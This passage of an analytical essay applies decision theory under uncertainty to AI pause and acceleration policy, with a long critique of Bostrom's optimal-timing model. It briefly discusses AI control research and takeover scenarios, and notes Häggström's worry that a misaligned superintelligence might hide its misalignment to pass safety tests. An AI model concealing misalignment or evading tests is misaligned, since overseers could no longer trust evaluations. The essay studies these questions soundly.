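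"Build, test, and pause only if tests fail" is an adaptive strategy of the same kind, with a failed test as its trigger. Its lead time is the time needed to bring about a pause. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate and the tests give six months' warning, governments have to begin negotiating eighteen months before any test fails. AI also has no measure as simple as a tide gauge. If tests missed half of all failures, the strategy's score for hard alignment would drop from 55 to 30, and testing would be the best option only at probabilities between about 6% and 21%.

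### Options that someone can carry out

Listing an option that nobody can carry out distorts a comparison as much as leaving out a real one. A company can stop its own training runs or lobby for a treaty, but it can't choose a five-year pause that every other company obeys. The comparison should leave out that pause and score the other two options separately.

Adaptive strategies are especially prone to this problem because they depend on what people will do later. Suppose the developer, with rivals close behind and investors waiting, has only a 50% chance of pausing after a failed test. If ignoring a failed test leads to the same outcomes as going now, testing scores 99 if alignment is easy and 27.5 if it is hard. The pause then scores higher than testing once the probability that alignment is hard exceeds about 22%, instead of 61.5%.

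That calculation assumes the five-year pause is certain to hold. If it also had a 50% chance of collapsing into going now, it would score 95 and 30, and testing would again be the best option up to 61.5%. Advocates on both sides tend to compare a perfectly executed version of their own plan with a realistic version of the alternative, but the comparison is fair only if they apply the same doubts to both.

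### Outcomes that nobody has listed

A table can also leave out outcomes. A pause or acceleration may have consequences that no one has thought of, and they might matter more than the ones listed.

In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about distant consequences. Any small act, such as helping someone across a road, might change who is born centuries later, but there is no more reason to expect this to turn out well than badly. Greaves thought it reasonable to ignore such effects. In other cases, which she called complex cluelessness, there are systematic reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to be good and others to expect them to be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

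In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) combined this problem with maximality, the rule that rejects an option only if a single rival beats it at every probability. A donor might be choosing between a charity that saves a child's life for about $5,000 by preventing malaria and one that grants a sick child's wish for about $7,500. Saving lives also affects population, economic growth and perhaps the risk of future catastrophes. If the evidence allows probabilities on which those effects are bad enough, maximality doesn't require the donor to prefer saving the life, even though that choice seems obvious.

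DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further, arguing that people who care equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times have no reason based on total consequences to prefer any strategy to any other. He calls the problem unawareness. Some outcomes haven't occurred to us, and we understand others only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over" could mean that humans get nothing, or that they keep 1% of the reachable universe. One reasonable person might put 80% on the first and 20% on the second, while another might reverse those figures. DiGiovanni calculates each strategy's expected value under every such weighting, including different guesses about a "catch-all" outcome that covers everything nobody has thought of. He counts one strategy as better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

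His worked example is research on AI control, meaning safeguards that limit the harm a misaligned system can do. Such research might reduce the chance of an AI takeover, but it might also make companies complacent. He supposes that it could lower the chance of a takeover by up to 2 percentage points or raise it by up to 1. It could also lower the chance that relatively benevolent humans shape the long-term future by up to half a point or raise it by up to 1 point. He admits that he made these numbers up, and says that anyone who offers narrower ranges would be guessing too.

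We also can't assume that the missing outcomes resemble the ones we know about. People who are keen to act may think more readily of reasons why acting would help. For example, they may see that a campaign for AI welfare could benefit AI systems but miss the possibility that public sympathy could make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to decide how much discovering one such danger should change our view of the dangers we haven't discovered.

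Anyone who claims that a policy helps in every possible future has checked an incomplete list of futures, which seriously weakens the claim. The omission doesn't support their opponents, since acceleration, a pause and doing nothing all have unlisted consequences.

### How strong the replies are

The simplest reply is that unknown good effects and unknown bad effects cancel out on average. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), a summary of the argument and the main objections to it, answers that not knowing whether the net effect is good or bad is different from knowing that the effects balance. If they did balance, discovering one new danger would upset the balance. That seems right for complex cluelessness, though the cancellation reply still works for small chance effects on who is born.

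Another reply is that the argument proves too much, since we are also unaware of many possible consequences of everyday choices and still make them sensibly. DiGiovanni says that everyday comparisons usually come out the same however we fill in the missing details, while comparisons of the whole future do not. Ben West, in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that this difference can be measured. A beginner at chess may like a move that wins a pawn until a stronger player sees that it is a blunder. Chess engines estimate how likely further search is to bring such reversals, and stop when the chance is low enough. So unawareness alone doesn't prevent confident decisions. But the rate of reversals in chess can be estimated from millions of finished games, whereas nobody has seen how even one AI strategy affects the distant future.

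Other critics blame maximality. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone who puts the chance that an AI pause lowers existential risk anywhere between 45% and 65%. If a pause that backfires would do as much harm as a successful one does good, maximality gives this person no reason to prefer the pause, although pausing has the higher expected value at most probabilities in the range. Magnus Vinding, in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that preferences should come in degrees, so that one probability that reverses the ranking doesn't completely change the verdict. One formula he suggests divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values by half the sum of the ranges' widths.

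In the earlier example with probabilities from 10% to 20%, the pause is worth between 84 and 87, and going now is worth between 80 and 90. The formula gives 0.5/6.5, or about 0.08 in favour of the pause, which seems a fair description of a slight lean. It does worse for probabilities from 20% to 50%, where it gives about 0.74. That looks like a partial preference, though the pause is better at every probability in the range. Like interval dominance, the formula doesn't account for a single probability determining both scores. Vinding doesn't firmly endorse this formula, and the general idea of degrees doesn't depend on it.

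Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* builds on Walley's point that some random mixture of other options usually beats an option that is never best. So people who accept DiGiovanni's framework can still reject many options, even if they haven't worked out which mixture is better. Thornley compares this to remembering that you once found a third option clearly better than option B but forgetting what it was, in which case choosing B would seem wrong.

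A commenter replied that an option can rule out others only if it is available. That seems the more useful principle for AI policy. Knowing that a better policy exists is a reason to look for it, but a government that must act before finding it still has to choose from the policies it has. Thornley also suggested that comparing an option with slight variations of itself, such as giving a cent more or less to charity, could be a quick way to spot options that are never best. He withdrew the test after another commenter found a flaw.

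Will Aldred's *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) describes how judges assessed these arguments in a contest that drew 76 essays replying to DiGiovanni. One judge praised Thornley's argument but noted that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one view and terrible on another view that recommends leaving to campaign for a pause. The judges said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the replies fail, because two of the three judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni himself.

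In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) defend simple rules of thumb as a reasonable way for clueless people to decide. DiGiovanni replies that someone who follows a rule to improve total consequences needs a reason to think it does so. Engineers have such reasons on a smaller scale. In *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, Gutfraind (2023) collected more than 110 strategies that practitioners use, including several layers of defence and cheap parts designed to break before expensive ones. These strategies can protect a power station from a shock that nobody predicted, because the engineers know what they want to protect. They help much less against unforeseen effects that the strategy itself might have elsewhere.

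The most useful reply for governments is that the problem depends on whose interests count. DiGiovanni limits his conclusion to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, and says that rules against dishonesty, for example, can still guide people. A government that mainly cares about its own citizens over the next few decades has fewer unlisted outcomes to consider, although superintelligence could make even those decades hard to foresee.

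If no outcome can score above 100 or below 0, we can calculate how much the unlisted outcomes matter. Let *u* be the chance that something unlisted happens, and assume it is the same for both options. If something unlisted does happen, the pause could score up to 100 points less than going now, so the pause is sure to have the higher expected value only if its lead in the listed states exceeds 100*u*/(1 − *u*). If *u* is 5%, the lead has to be above about 5.3 points, and the chance that alignment is hard (if nothing unlisted happens) has to be above about 22%, up from 14.3%. If *u* is 30%, that chance has to be above about 76%. Once *u* reaches 37.5%, even certainty that alignment is hard is not enough. Anyone who thinks some outcomes are far worse than extinction would have to extend the scale below zero, and then even a small *u* could reverse the choice.

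## Ranges and correlations among uncertain quantities

A comparison that includes every option and outcome can still mislead if the analyst changes only one assumption at a time. Suppose a pause gains 100 points if alignment is hard and the pause holds internationally, and loses 10 points otherwise. An advocate gives each condition a 50% chance and treats them as independent, so learning about one wouldn't change the chance of the other. The chance that both are true is then 25%, and the pause gains 17.5 points on average.

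One critic puts the chance that alignment is hard at only 20%, and the pause still gains 1 point. Another accepts the 50% chance that alignment is hard but gives the pause only a 20% chance of holding, and again it gains 1 point. The advocate could truthfully report that the conclusion survives each objection. But if both critics are right, the pause loses 5.6 points.

Opponents of a pause can make the same mistake. If they start from 20% for each condition and raise only one to 40%, the pause still loses 1.2 points, so it looks like a bad idea even if either estimate is too low. If they raise both to 40%, the pause gains 7.6 points.

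People test assumptions one at a time because it takes far less work than testing them in combination. With ten uncertain quantities that can each be low, middling or high, changing one at a time from the middle means checking only 21 of the 59,049 possible combinations. The unchecked combinations include every case where two assumptions go wrong together.

### The chance that both conditions are true

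The average gain from this pause depends on a single number, the chance *q* that both conditions are true:

average gain = 100*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 110*q* − 10

The pause breaks even when *q* is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Even if everyone agrees that each condition has a 30% chance, that doesn't determine *q*.

| How the conditions are related | Chance that both are true | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | −10 |
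| They are independent | 9% | −0.1 |
| They always coincide | 30% | +23 |

Two people could accept both 30% figures and all the scores and still disagree by 33 points about the pause's value. Someone who multiplies 30% by 30% assumes independence, often without noticing.

For any two events A and B with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that both happen lies between these bounds:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *P*(A and B) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

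The upper bound holds because two events can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens. The lower bound holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 100% must overlap by at least the excess. For example, two events with a 70% chance each must happen together at least 40% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, they may never happen together.

These bounds imply that, however the two conditions are related, the pause gains on average if *a* + *b* − 1 is above 1/11 (for instance, if both chances are at least 55%) and loses on average if either chance is below 9%. In the large area between, an advocate has to make a claim about how the conditions are related.

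The joint probability can vary even more widely in longer chains of conditions. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 35% if they are independent, but it could be anything from 0% to 90% if they are not. Multiplying many probabilities can make almost any forecast look unlikely, so anyone who does it should explain why the steps are independent.

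### Whether a pause would hold when it is needed

The chance that the pause holds *if alignment is hard* is more useful here than the overall chance that it holds. When alignment has a 30% chance of being hard, this conditional chance must be above 30.3% for the pause to gain on average. There are plausible reasons to think it is much higher than that, and others to think it is much lower.

Visible danger might make states comply. If AI systems keep escaping control in ways that frighten governments, each government has its own reason to stop and less reason to suspect that the others will cheat. If this raises the conditional chance of compliance to 60%, the pause gains 9.8 points. But alignment could be hard even if the methods seem to work until systems become very capable, in which case governments may see no reason to comply until it is too late.

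On the other hand, the most capable systems may create both the greatest danger and the most intense race. A government that believes such a system would give it a decisive advantage has the strongest motive to cheat when cheating is most dangerous. If the conditional chance is 10%, the pause loses 6.7 points.

Both stories are compatible with an overall 30% chance that the pause holds. If alignment is easy, the pause would hold about 17% of the time in the first story and about 39% in the second. A survey that asked experts for the two chances separately couldn't distinguish between these stories.

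Correlation also matters for acceleration, because AI that can cure ageing may also be the AI that can do the most harm. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes that capable and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe. If these are independent, people get the cure without a catastrophe 40% of the time. If only AI that capable can cause a catastrophe, they get it 30% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe given such AI is 40%. In that case, weighing the cure against a 20% risk understates the risk by half, and a pause protects nobody from catastrophe if AI never becomes that capable.

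People are poor at judging the strength of these correlations by intuition. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) reviews experiments in which people both overestimated and underestimated the effect of dependencies among pieces of evidence. It is safer to work out the answer under a strong positive and a strong negative correlation and see whether the recommendation changes.

### How water planners draw their futures

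Planners who use Robust Decision Making and similar methods vary many quantities together, which avoids the mistake of varying them one at a time. But they still have to decide which combinations to test. They usually draw each quantity evenly from a wide range, independently of the others. The idea is that if the ranges are wide enough, a plan's robustness shouldn't depend on how the planners generated the futures. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022) calls this "scenario neutrality". Several groups have tested it, and it often fails.

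Julianne Quinn and colleagues tested it in 2020 on the upper basin of the Colorado River, where hundreds of users hold rights to the water. They generated futures from the past century's records, from reconstructions of much older river flows, from climate projections, and from all three together. According to Eos, a magazine of earth science news, the choice among these four designs could strongly affect how shortages fell on different users and which factors seemed most important to monitor. An agency that based an adaptive strategy on only one design might therefore spend decades monitoring the wrong factors.

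A later study of the same basin by Antonia Hadjimichael and colleagues varied human demand as well as climate. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, reports that the study cast doubt on the simple rule that users with senior water rights are always less vulnerable to scarcity. Neighbouring farmers with similar rights sometimes faced very different threats.

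Reis and Shortridge, also in 2020, analysed a reservoir system in Ethiopia four times, drawing the uncertain climate and economic quantities from a uniform distribution, a bell-shaped one, and a wider version of each. The wider distributions gave lower robustness scores. The conditions the analysis identified as dangerous also changed with the distribution, as Ciullo and colleagues note in their summary of the study.

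The largest of these experiments, reported in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020), is more reassuring. It used a standard imaginary problem in which a town releases pollution into a lake and has to limit it before the lake passes a threshold. The experiment compared 4,611 pollution-control strategies in 18,000 futures, grouped into 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures. Some sets covered the ranges evenly, some clustered around four contrasting futures, and some ran in a line from the worst future to the best. Sets of this last kind in effect assume a very strong correlation, because bad values of different quantities occur together.

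Changing how futures were sampled often changed a strategy's robustness score by more than 10%. Adding more futures made little difference, so a planner can't fix a skewed sample by making it bigger. The ranking of strategies usually changed little. The main exceptions were rankings based on measures that depend on the shape of the distribution of results, such as how lopsided it is.

The order of the strategies matters more to a decision-maker than their scores. Babich Morrow (2025) argues similarly in *From climate risk to action* that climate adaptation analysts, who usually test how uncertainty affects their estimate of the risk, should also test how it affects the decision. Still, McPhail and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether each pair of strategies stayed in the same order. Their 4,611 strategies make more than ten million pairs, so nearly all the pairs could agree even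 if the top strategy changed. McPhail and colleagues also warn that the result may be specific to the lake.

### When the top choice changes

The top-ranked option did change in a study by Ciullo and colleagues of flood protection along 115 kilometres of the Po in northern Italy. The options were to leave the levees alone, raise some of them, or strengthen the same ones. The main uncertainty was how high the water has to rise before a levee breaks. They ran 4,500 simulations of rare, very large floods, and drew the breaking point for each of 52 stretches uniformly at random between the top of the levee and two metres below it. An option succeeded in a run if damage stayed below the level that was exceeded in a quarter of runs with the existing levees.

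They then asked what would happen if the breaking points followed any of 15 bell-shaped distributions, centred between 0.6 and 1.3 metres below the top. They didn't need to run the simulations again, because they could give each run a weight:

weight of a run = its probability density under the new belief / its density under the original draw

A run counts double if its combination of breaking points is twice as likely under the new belief as under the even draw. The success rate is then the total weight of the successful runs divided by the number of runs.

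Five areas flooded under the existing levees. In one of them, strengthening the levees ranked first under the even draw, succeeding 81% of the time against 75% for the other two options, but it ranked first under none of the 15 alternatives. In two other areas, the best option was to raise the levees if they were weak and to leave them alone if they were strong. The best measure was the same under the even draw and all 15 alternatives in only two of the five areas.

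The range chosen for an uncertain quantity can determine which style of planning does better. McPhail and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment on airport planning by Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Vincent Marchau. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand for air travel, but the adaptive plan did better when the range was wide. So somebody who recommends an adaptive strategy because it did well in a wide range of futures has partly assumed the answer, unless they can defend the range.

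### What "holds in 90% of the cases tested" means

Suppose a town's water plan fails when rainfall is in the lowest 30% of the levels tested and demand is in the highest 30%, and holds otherwise. If analysts draw the two independently, the plan holds in 91% of futures. But droughts often come with heat, and people use more water when it is hot. If the lowest rainfall always comes with the highest demand, the plan holds in 70% of futures. If they never coincide, it holds in 100%.

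Results also depend on the ranges chosen for the uncertain quantities. Adding wetter futures would have lowered the failure rate of the Inland Empire's plan, and the pause in the earlier example is just as sensitive. If we keep its two conditions independent and draw the chance of each evenly from 0% to 100%, the pause has a positive average gain in 69% of cases. That share falls to 27% if both ranges run from 0% to 50%, and rises to more than 99.9% if they run from 30% to 100%. Anyone could therefore choose a range that gives the result they want and report it as a test of robustness.

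So counting cases brings back the probability judgement that the method was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad criticise planners for this when they weight futures equally. Choosing the ranges and correlations also involves a judgement, because leaving a future out gives it a weight of zero.

Reed, who worked on the Colorado study with Quinn, has a reasonable reply for the planners. He accepts that there is "no strictly neutral way" to explore such problems and describes the even draw as a starting point. Planners use it to find out which conditions would break a plan, and only then discuss with the people affected how likely those conditions are. On this view, the useful finding is that the plan fails when drought and high demand coincide, and nobody should read the 91% as a forecast.

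That answers part of the criticism. It would answer more if the dangerous conditions had stayed the same however the planners drew the futures, but in Colorado and Ethiopia they changed. Reed also suggests varying the method of drawing futures, and Quinn and colleagues recommend testing several competing hypotheses about the future. Reweighting makes this easy and shows which disagreements matter. In the two areas along the Po where the best measure changes, the authorities need to find out whether the levees are weak, which engineers can investigate, but they don't need to agree on a full distribution of breaking points.

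Reweighting only changes how much each run counts, so it can't add futures that nobody sampled. This is a good reason to start with wide ranges, as Reis and Shortridge recommend, and to treat the resulting percentages as provisional. A planner who does all this can say that a plan ranked first under every belief tested. This claim is much better than "it holds in 90% of cases" because a critic can look at the list of beliefs and name one that is missing.

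### Averting several catastrophes at once

Policies can interact with each other, just as uncertainties can. When a levee on the Po breaks upstream, it lowers the flood downstream. Ciullo and colleagues found that strengthening the levees could cause damage in a downstream area that had previously stayed dry, so judging the measure properly requires looking at more than one area.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that protection against unrelated disasters has a similar problem. They measure the value of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption, now and in future, that people would give up to avert it. In their simplest example, people consume 1 unit today. Two catastrophes are certain to strike at a later date. Each will halve consumption, so together they will leave a quarter of a unit. Well-being at each date is −1 divided by consumption, so a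 loss hurts more when people are poorer.

If people avert neither catastrophe, their well-being adds up to −1 − 4, or −5. Averting one at no cost would raise it to −3, and giving up 40% of consumption would then bring it back to −5, so averting one is worth 40% of consumption. By the same reasoning, averting both is worth 60%, less than twice as much. Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of whatever people have left.

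| Catastrophes averted | Total well-being |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5 |
| One | −3 / 0.65 = −4.62 |
| Both | −2 / 0.65² = −4.73 |

Averting each catastrophe is worth more than the 35% it costs, yet people do best by averting exactly one. Paying to avert the first leaves them poorer, and averting the second is then worth only 33% of what remains. The threat of the second catastrophe also affects the value of averting the first. If only one catastrophe had threatened them, averting it would have been worth 33%, and they should not have paid 35%.

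In their full model, catastrophes strike at random and can recur. Martin and Pindyck sum up the result as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let *w* be the share of consumption that averting a catastrophe is worth and *t* the share it costs. With the same attitude to risk as in the example, define *B* = *w*/(1 − *w*) and *K* = *t*/(1 − *t*). People should then avert whichever set of catastrophes gives the highest value of

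(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Following this rule can mean leaving the most serious catastrophe alone. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which the first is the best one to avert if people can avert only one. Averting all three is better, but averting only the second and third is best. In an invented example, averting the first is worth 71% of consumption and costs 50%, while averting each of the others is worth 50% and costs 17%. The first alone scores 1.72, either of the others alone 1.66, all three 1.88, and the second and third together 2.07. Someone who dealt with the worst threat first and then considered the rest would choose the wrong set.

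Many small threats raise the same difficulty. If there are many catastrophes, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, people should avert only 17 of them, or 9 or fewer if they are more averse to risk. Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real threats, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* notes that the choice among the seven depends in a complicated way on people's risk aversion and patience.

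The model treats a catastrophe as a loss of consumption. If the catastrophe is extinction, dealing with one risk can make it more valuable to deal with another, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's example doing so made the other less valuable to address. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of extinction, each with a 50% chance, so its chance of survival is 25%. Removing one risk raises that to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points, and removing the other as well raises it to 100%, a gain of 50. The value of a pause therefore depends on what governments do about pandemics and nuclear war. Whether their efforts make the pause more or less worthwhile depends partly on whether the AI catastrophe would make people poorer or kill everyone.

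## The argument that acceleration is worth high risk

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case for accepting a high risk of extinction. Some people who worry about AI, including Yampolskiy, have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient, but the disease will eventually be fatal without it.

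About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on building it. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He judges each launch date only by how it affects people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting standard. By that standard, even someone very pessimistic about AI can have reason to want superintelligence soon.

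### Launching now or never

Suppose people alive today will live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence goes well, its medicine might hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a risk of *x*, launching now gives people 1,400(1 − *x*) years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if

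1,400(1 − *x*) > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The break-even formula gives the same answer. Never launching forgoes 1,360 years of life if the launch would have succeeded and saves 40 if it would have failed, so the break-even probability of failure is 1,360/(1,360 + 40), or 97%. Of the estimates quoted at the start, only Yampolskiy's 99.99% is higher. Bostrom considers the 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people copy their minds onto computers.

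The highest acceptable risk falls quickly if success brings less. If people would live 60 more years instead of 1,400, launching is better only when 60(1 − *x*) > 40, so the risk must be below one third. If those years were twice as good as life is now, the limit would be two thirds. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should therefore launch if success would bring 1,400 more years, but not if it would bring 60 years no better than life is now.

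Many readers took the 97% as a recommendation. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the model doesn't show that such a risk is "acceptable", only that life expectancy would rise. He describes the calculation fairly, but his tables of these limits are headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so the misreading is partly his fault.

The critic Bostrom was answering had a stronger objection, which concerns a footnote in the paper that allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model then gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it at least leaves some humans alive. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from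 letting a technology go ahead, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when the chances were equal. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out.

### Choosing a date

The 97% limit applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom next lets people choose the date, while safety research reduces the risk and people go on dying. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400). Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

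*p* × *r* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. On the right, *m*₀(1 − *p*) is the rate at which people die who would have survived a launch today, and *m*₁ is a small credit for the time that people live while they wait. Rearranging gives the highest risk at which to launch:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and this threshold is 18.6%. Someone who starts from a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years for it to fall to that level before launching, and someone who starts from 80% should wait 13.8 years. So when waiting is an option, the highest risk at which someone should launch immediately falls from 97% to 18.6%.

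| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand wait of 31.4, a misprint that a commenter found by recalculating the table.)

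Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves nothing, and it needn't last long if safety work goes very fast. The longest waits come when progress is moderate. Two people who both put the risk at 50% can disagree by nine years about when to launch, just because one expects safety work to progress 1% a year and the other expects 10%.

The model does not keep postponing the launch forever as long as the risk is falling. A commenter had worried that if it gave a wait of three years, it would give three years again when rerun a year later. But if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it is 45% after one year, and the remaining wait is 8.4 years. Bostrom does describe two ways in which people might put off a launch indefinitely. They could keep deciding "not today", like a swimmer at the edge of cold water, or each new group of leaders could be healthy enough to gain from waiting.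 He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but is more worried about it if a single body controls the date.

The short waits depend on assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it is far too high for the next few years because most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the launch threshold with 10% progress would be about 6% instead of 18.6%, and someone starting from a 20% risk would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so 11 years is too long, but eight months is much too short. The assumption matters less in the later models, where impatience gives people another reason to hurry.

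### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is discounting, which gives later years of life less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The second refinement treats life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now. The third is diminishing value, which makes ten extra years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390.

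The table adds these assumptions one after another. The now-or-never limits follow from his formulas, and the waits are his.

| Assumptions | Now-or-never limit | Wait at 50% risk, 1% progress | Wait at 50% risk, 10% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | None | 9.4 years |
| Add 3% discounting | 44% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Add life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
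| Add diminishing value | 61% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes don't overturn his basic result. That is about right when safety progress is 10% a year, since the best wait stays between about 7 and 11 years. His conclusion is less convincing at 1% a year, where the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years. The 97% limit also doesn't hold under ordinary discounting. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in quality, someone who shares Irving's estimate of 50% should prefer never launching to launching now.

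The last refinement is also weaker than it sounds. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between dying immediately and living twice as long. Under the value he uses, taken from health economics, a person would reject that bet but accept a coin flip between death and living about 2.6 times as long. Ignoring discounting, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 102 years. Many people would refuse that too, and for them the model's recommended launch date is too early.

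### Rushing to the capability, then pausing

In the models so far, safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once the system is finished, because researchers could study the system itself and use it in their work. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five and 2% after that. If the system were ready today, the best pause before releasing it would be 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more.

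These pauses end exactly when the assumed progress slows down, so their length mostly reflects the schedule Bostrom chose. But if safety work is much more productive once researchers have the real system, that is the best time to pause, whatever the exact dates.

When Bostrom also lets people choose how fast to develop the system, the best plan is often to get there as fast as possible and then pause. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system is ten years away and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan in his model is to reach it immediately and wait 1.3 years.

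How much does this advice depend on the pause actually happening? Take a starting risk of 50%, and suppose that ordinary development takes ten years, during which safety work removes 5% of the risk each year. Using Bostrom's schedule, but counting all years equally, life expectancy comes out like this:

| Route | Release when ready | Pause for 1.3 years first |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the capability at once | 700 years | 1,002 years |
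| Take ten years | 773 years | 900 years |

Rushing gains about 102 years if the pause follows and loses about 73 if it doesn't. If the chance of a pause is the same on both routes, rushing is better only when that chance is above about 42%. But the chance may be lower after rushing, since racing to the capability could make developers less willing to stop. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who leads now, and that any lead is only a few months. A developer therefore couldn't pause for 1.3 years and stay ahead unless its rivals also stopped.

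### Letting tests decide

The last model drops the assumption that people know the risk. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, and the chance that the system fails it equals its true risk at that moment. They update their beliefs with Bayes' rule and decide again whether to launch.

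The best plan is then an adaptive strategy rather than a fixed date. If the system is ready today, the average wait ranges from 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1% to 8.9 years when it is 99%. Tests can make the average launch later or earlier, and expected value rises in an example of each. In one scenario, tests delay the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they bring it forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

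This is the strongest part of Bostrom's argument, because people who disagree about the risk could agree on the tests and on what to do after each result. But it works only if dangerous systems fail the tests. In the model, a system with a 99% chance of causing catastrophe fails 99 tests in 100. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing tests, a run of passes would be poor evidence of safety. Bostrom also says that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

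### High risk and slow progress may go together

Bostrom varies the starting risk and the rate of safety progress independently. His tables show every combination, which avoids the mistake of changing one assumption at a time, but they don't show which combinations are likely. If alignment is hard, the starting risk is probably high and progress is probably slow. The testing model excludes this link, because a system that starts at 99% risk gets safer at the same percentage rate as one that starts at 1%.

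Suppose the starting risk is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, and progress is equally likely to cut the remaining risk by 50% or 1% a year. If the two are independent, the best single launch date is 3.5 years away, when the average risk is 26%. If the higher risk always comes with slower progress, the best date is only slightly earlier, at 2.8 years, but the average risk is much higher, at 40%. The correlation also makes evidence about which case holds more valuable, because people who knew they were in the bad case would wait 14.3 years, while people who knew they were in the good case would wait only 2.6.

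### Counting only people who are alive

Bostrom varies many assumptions but always counts only existing people, and his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares depends on this. "Everyone dies" means something different in his slogan than in theirs. If nobody builds superintelligence, people die one at a time, and their children and grandchildren carry on, whereas if somebody builds it and Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody is left. These outcomes are equally bad only if all that matters is how long people now alive go on living.

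A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how a little concern for later generations would change the result. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting eight months gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that to make humanity's survival more likely could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. The same sacrifice would delay every launch in Bostrom's first table of dates by at least four years. People who care mostly about themselves and slightly about the future should therefore be in much less of a hurry than the paper suggests.

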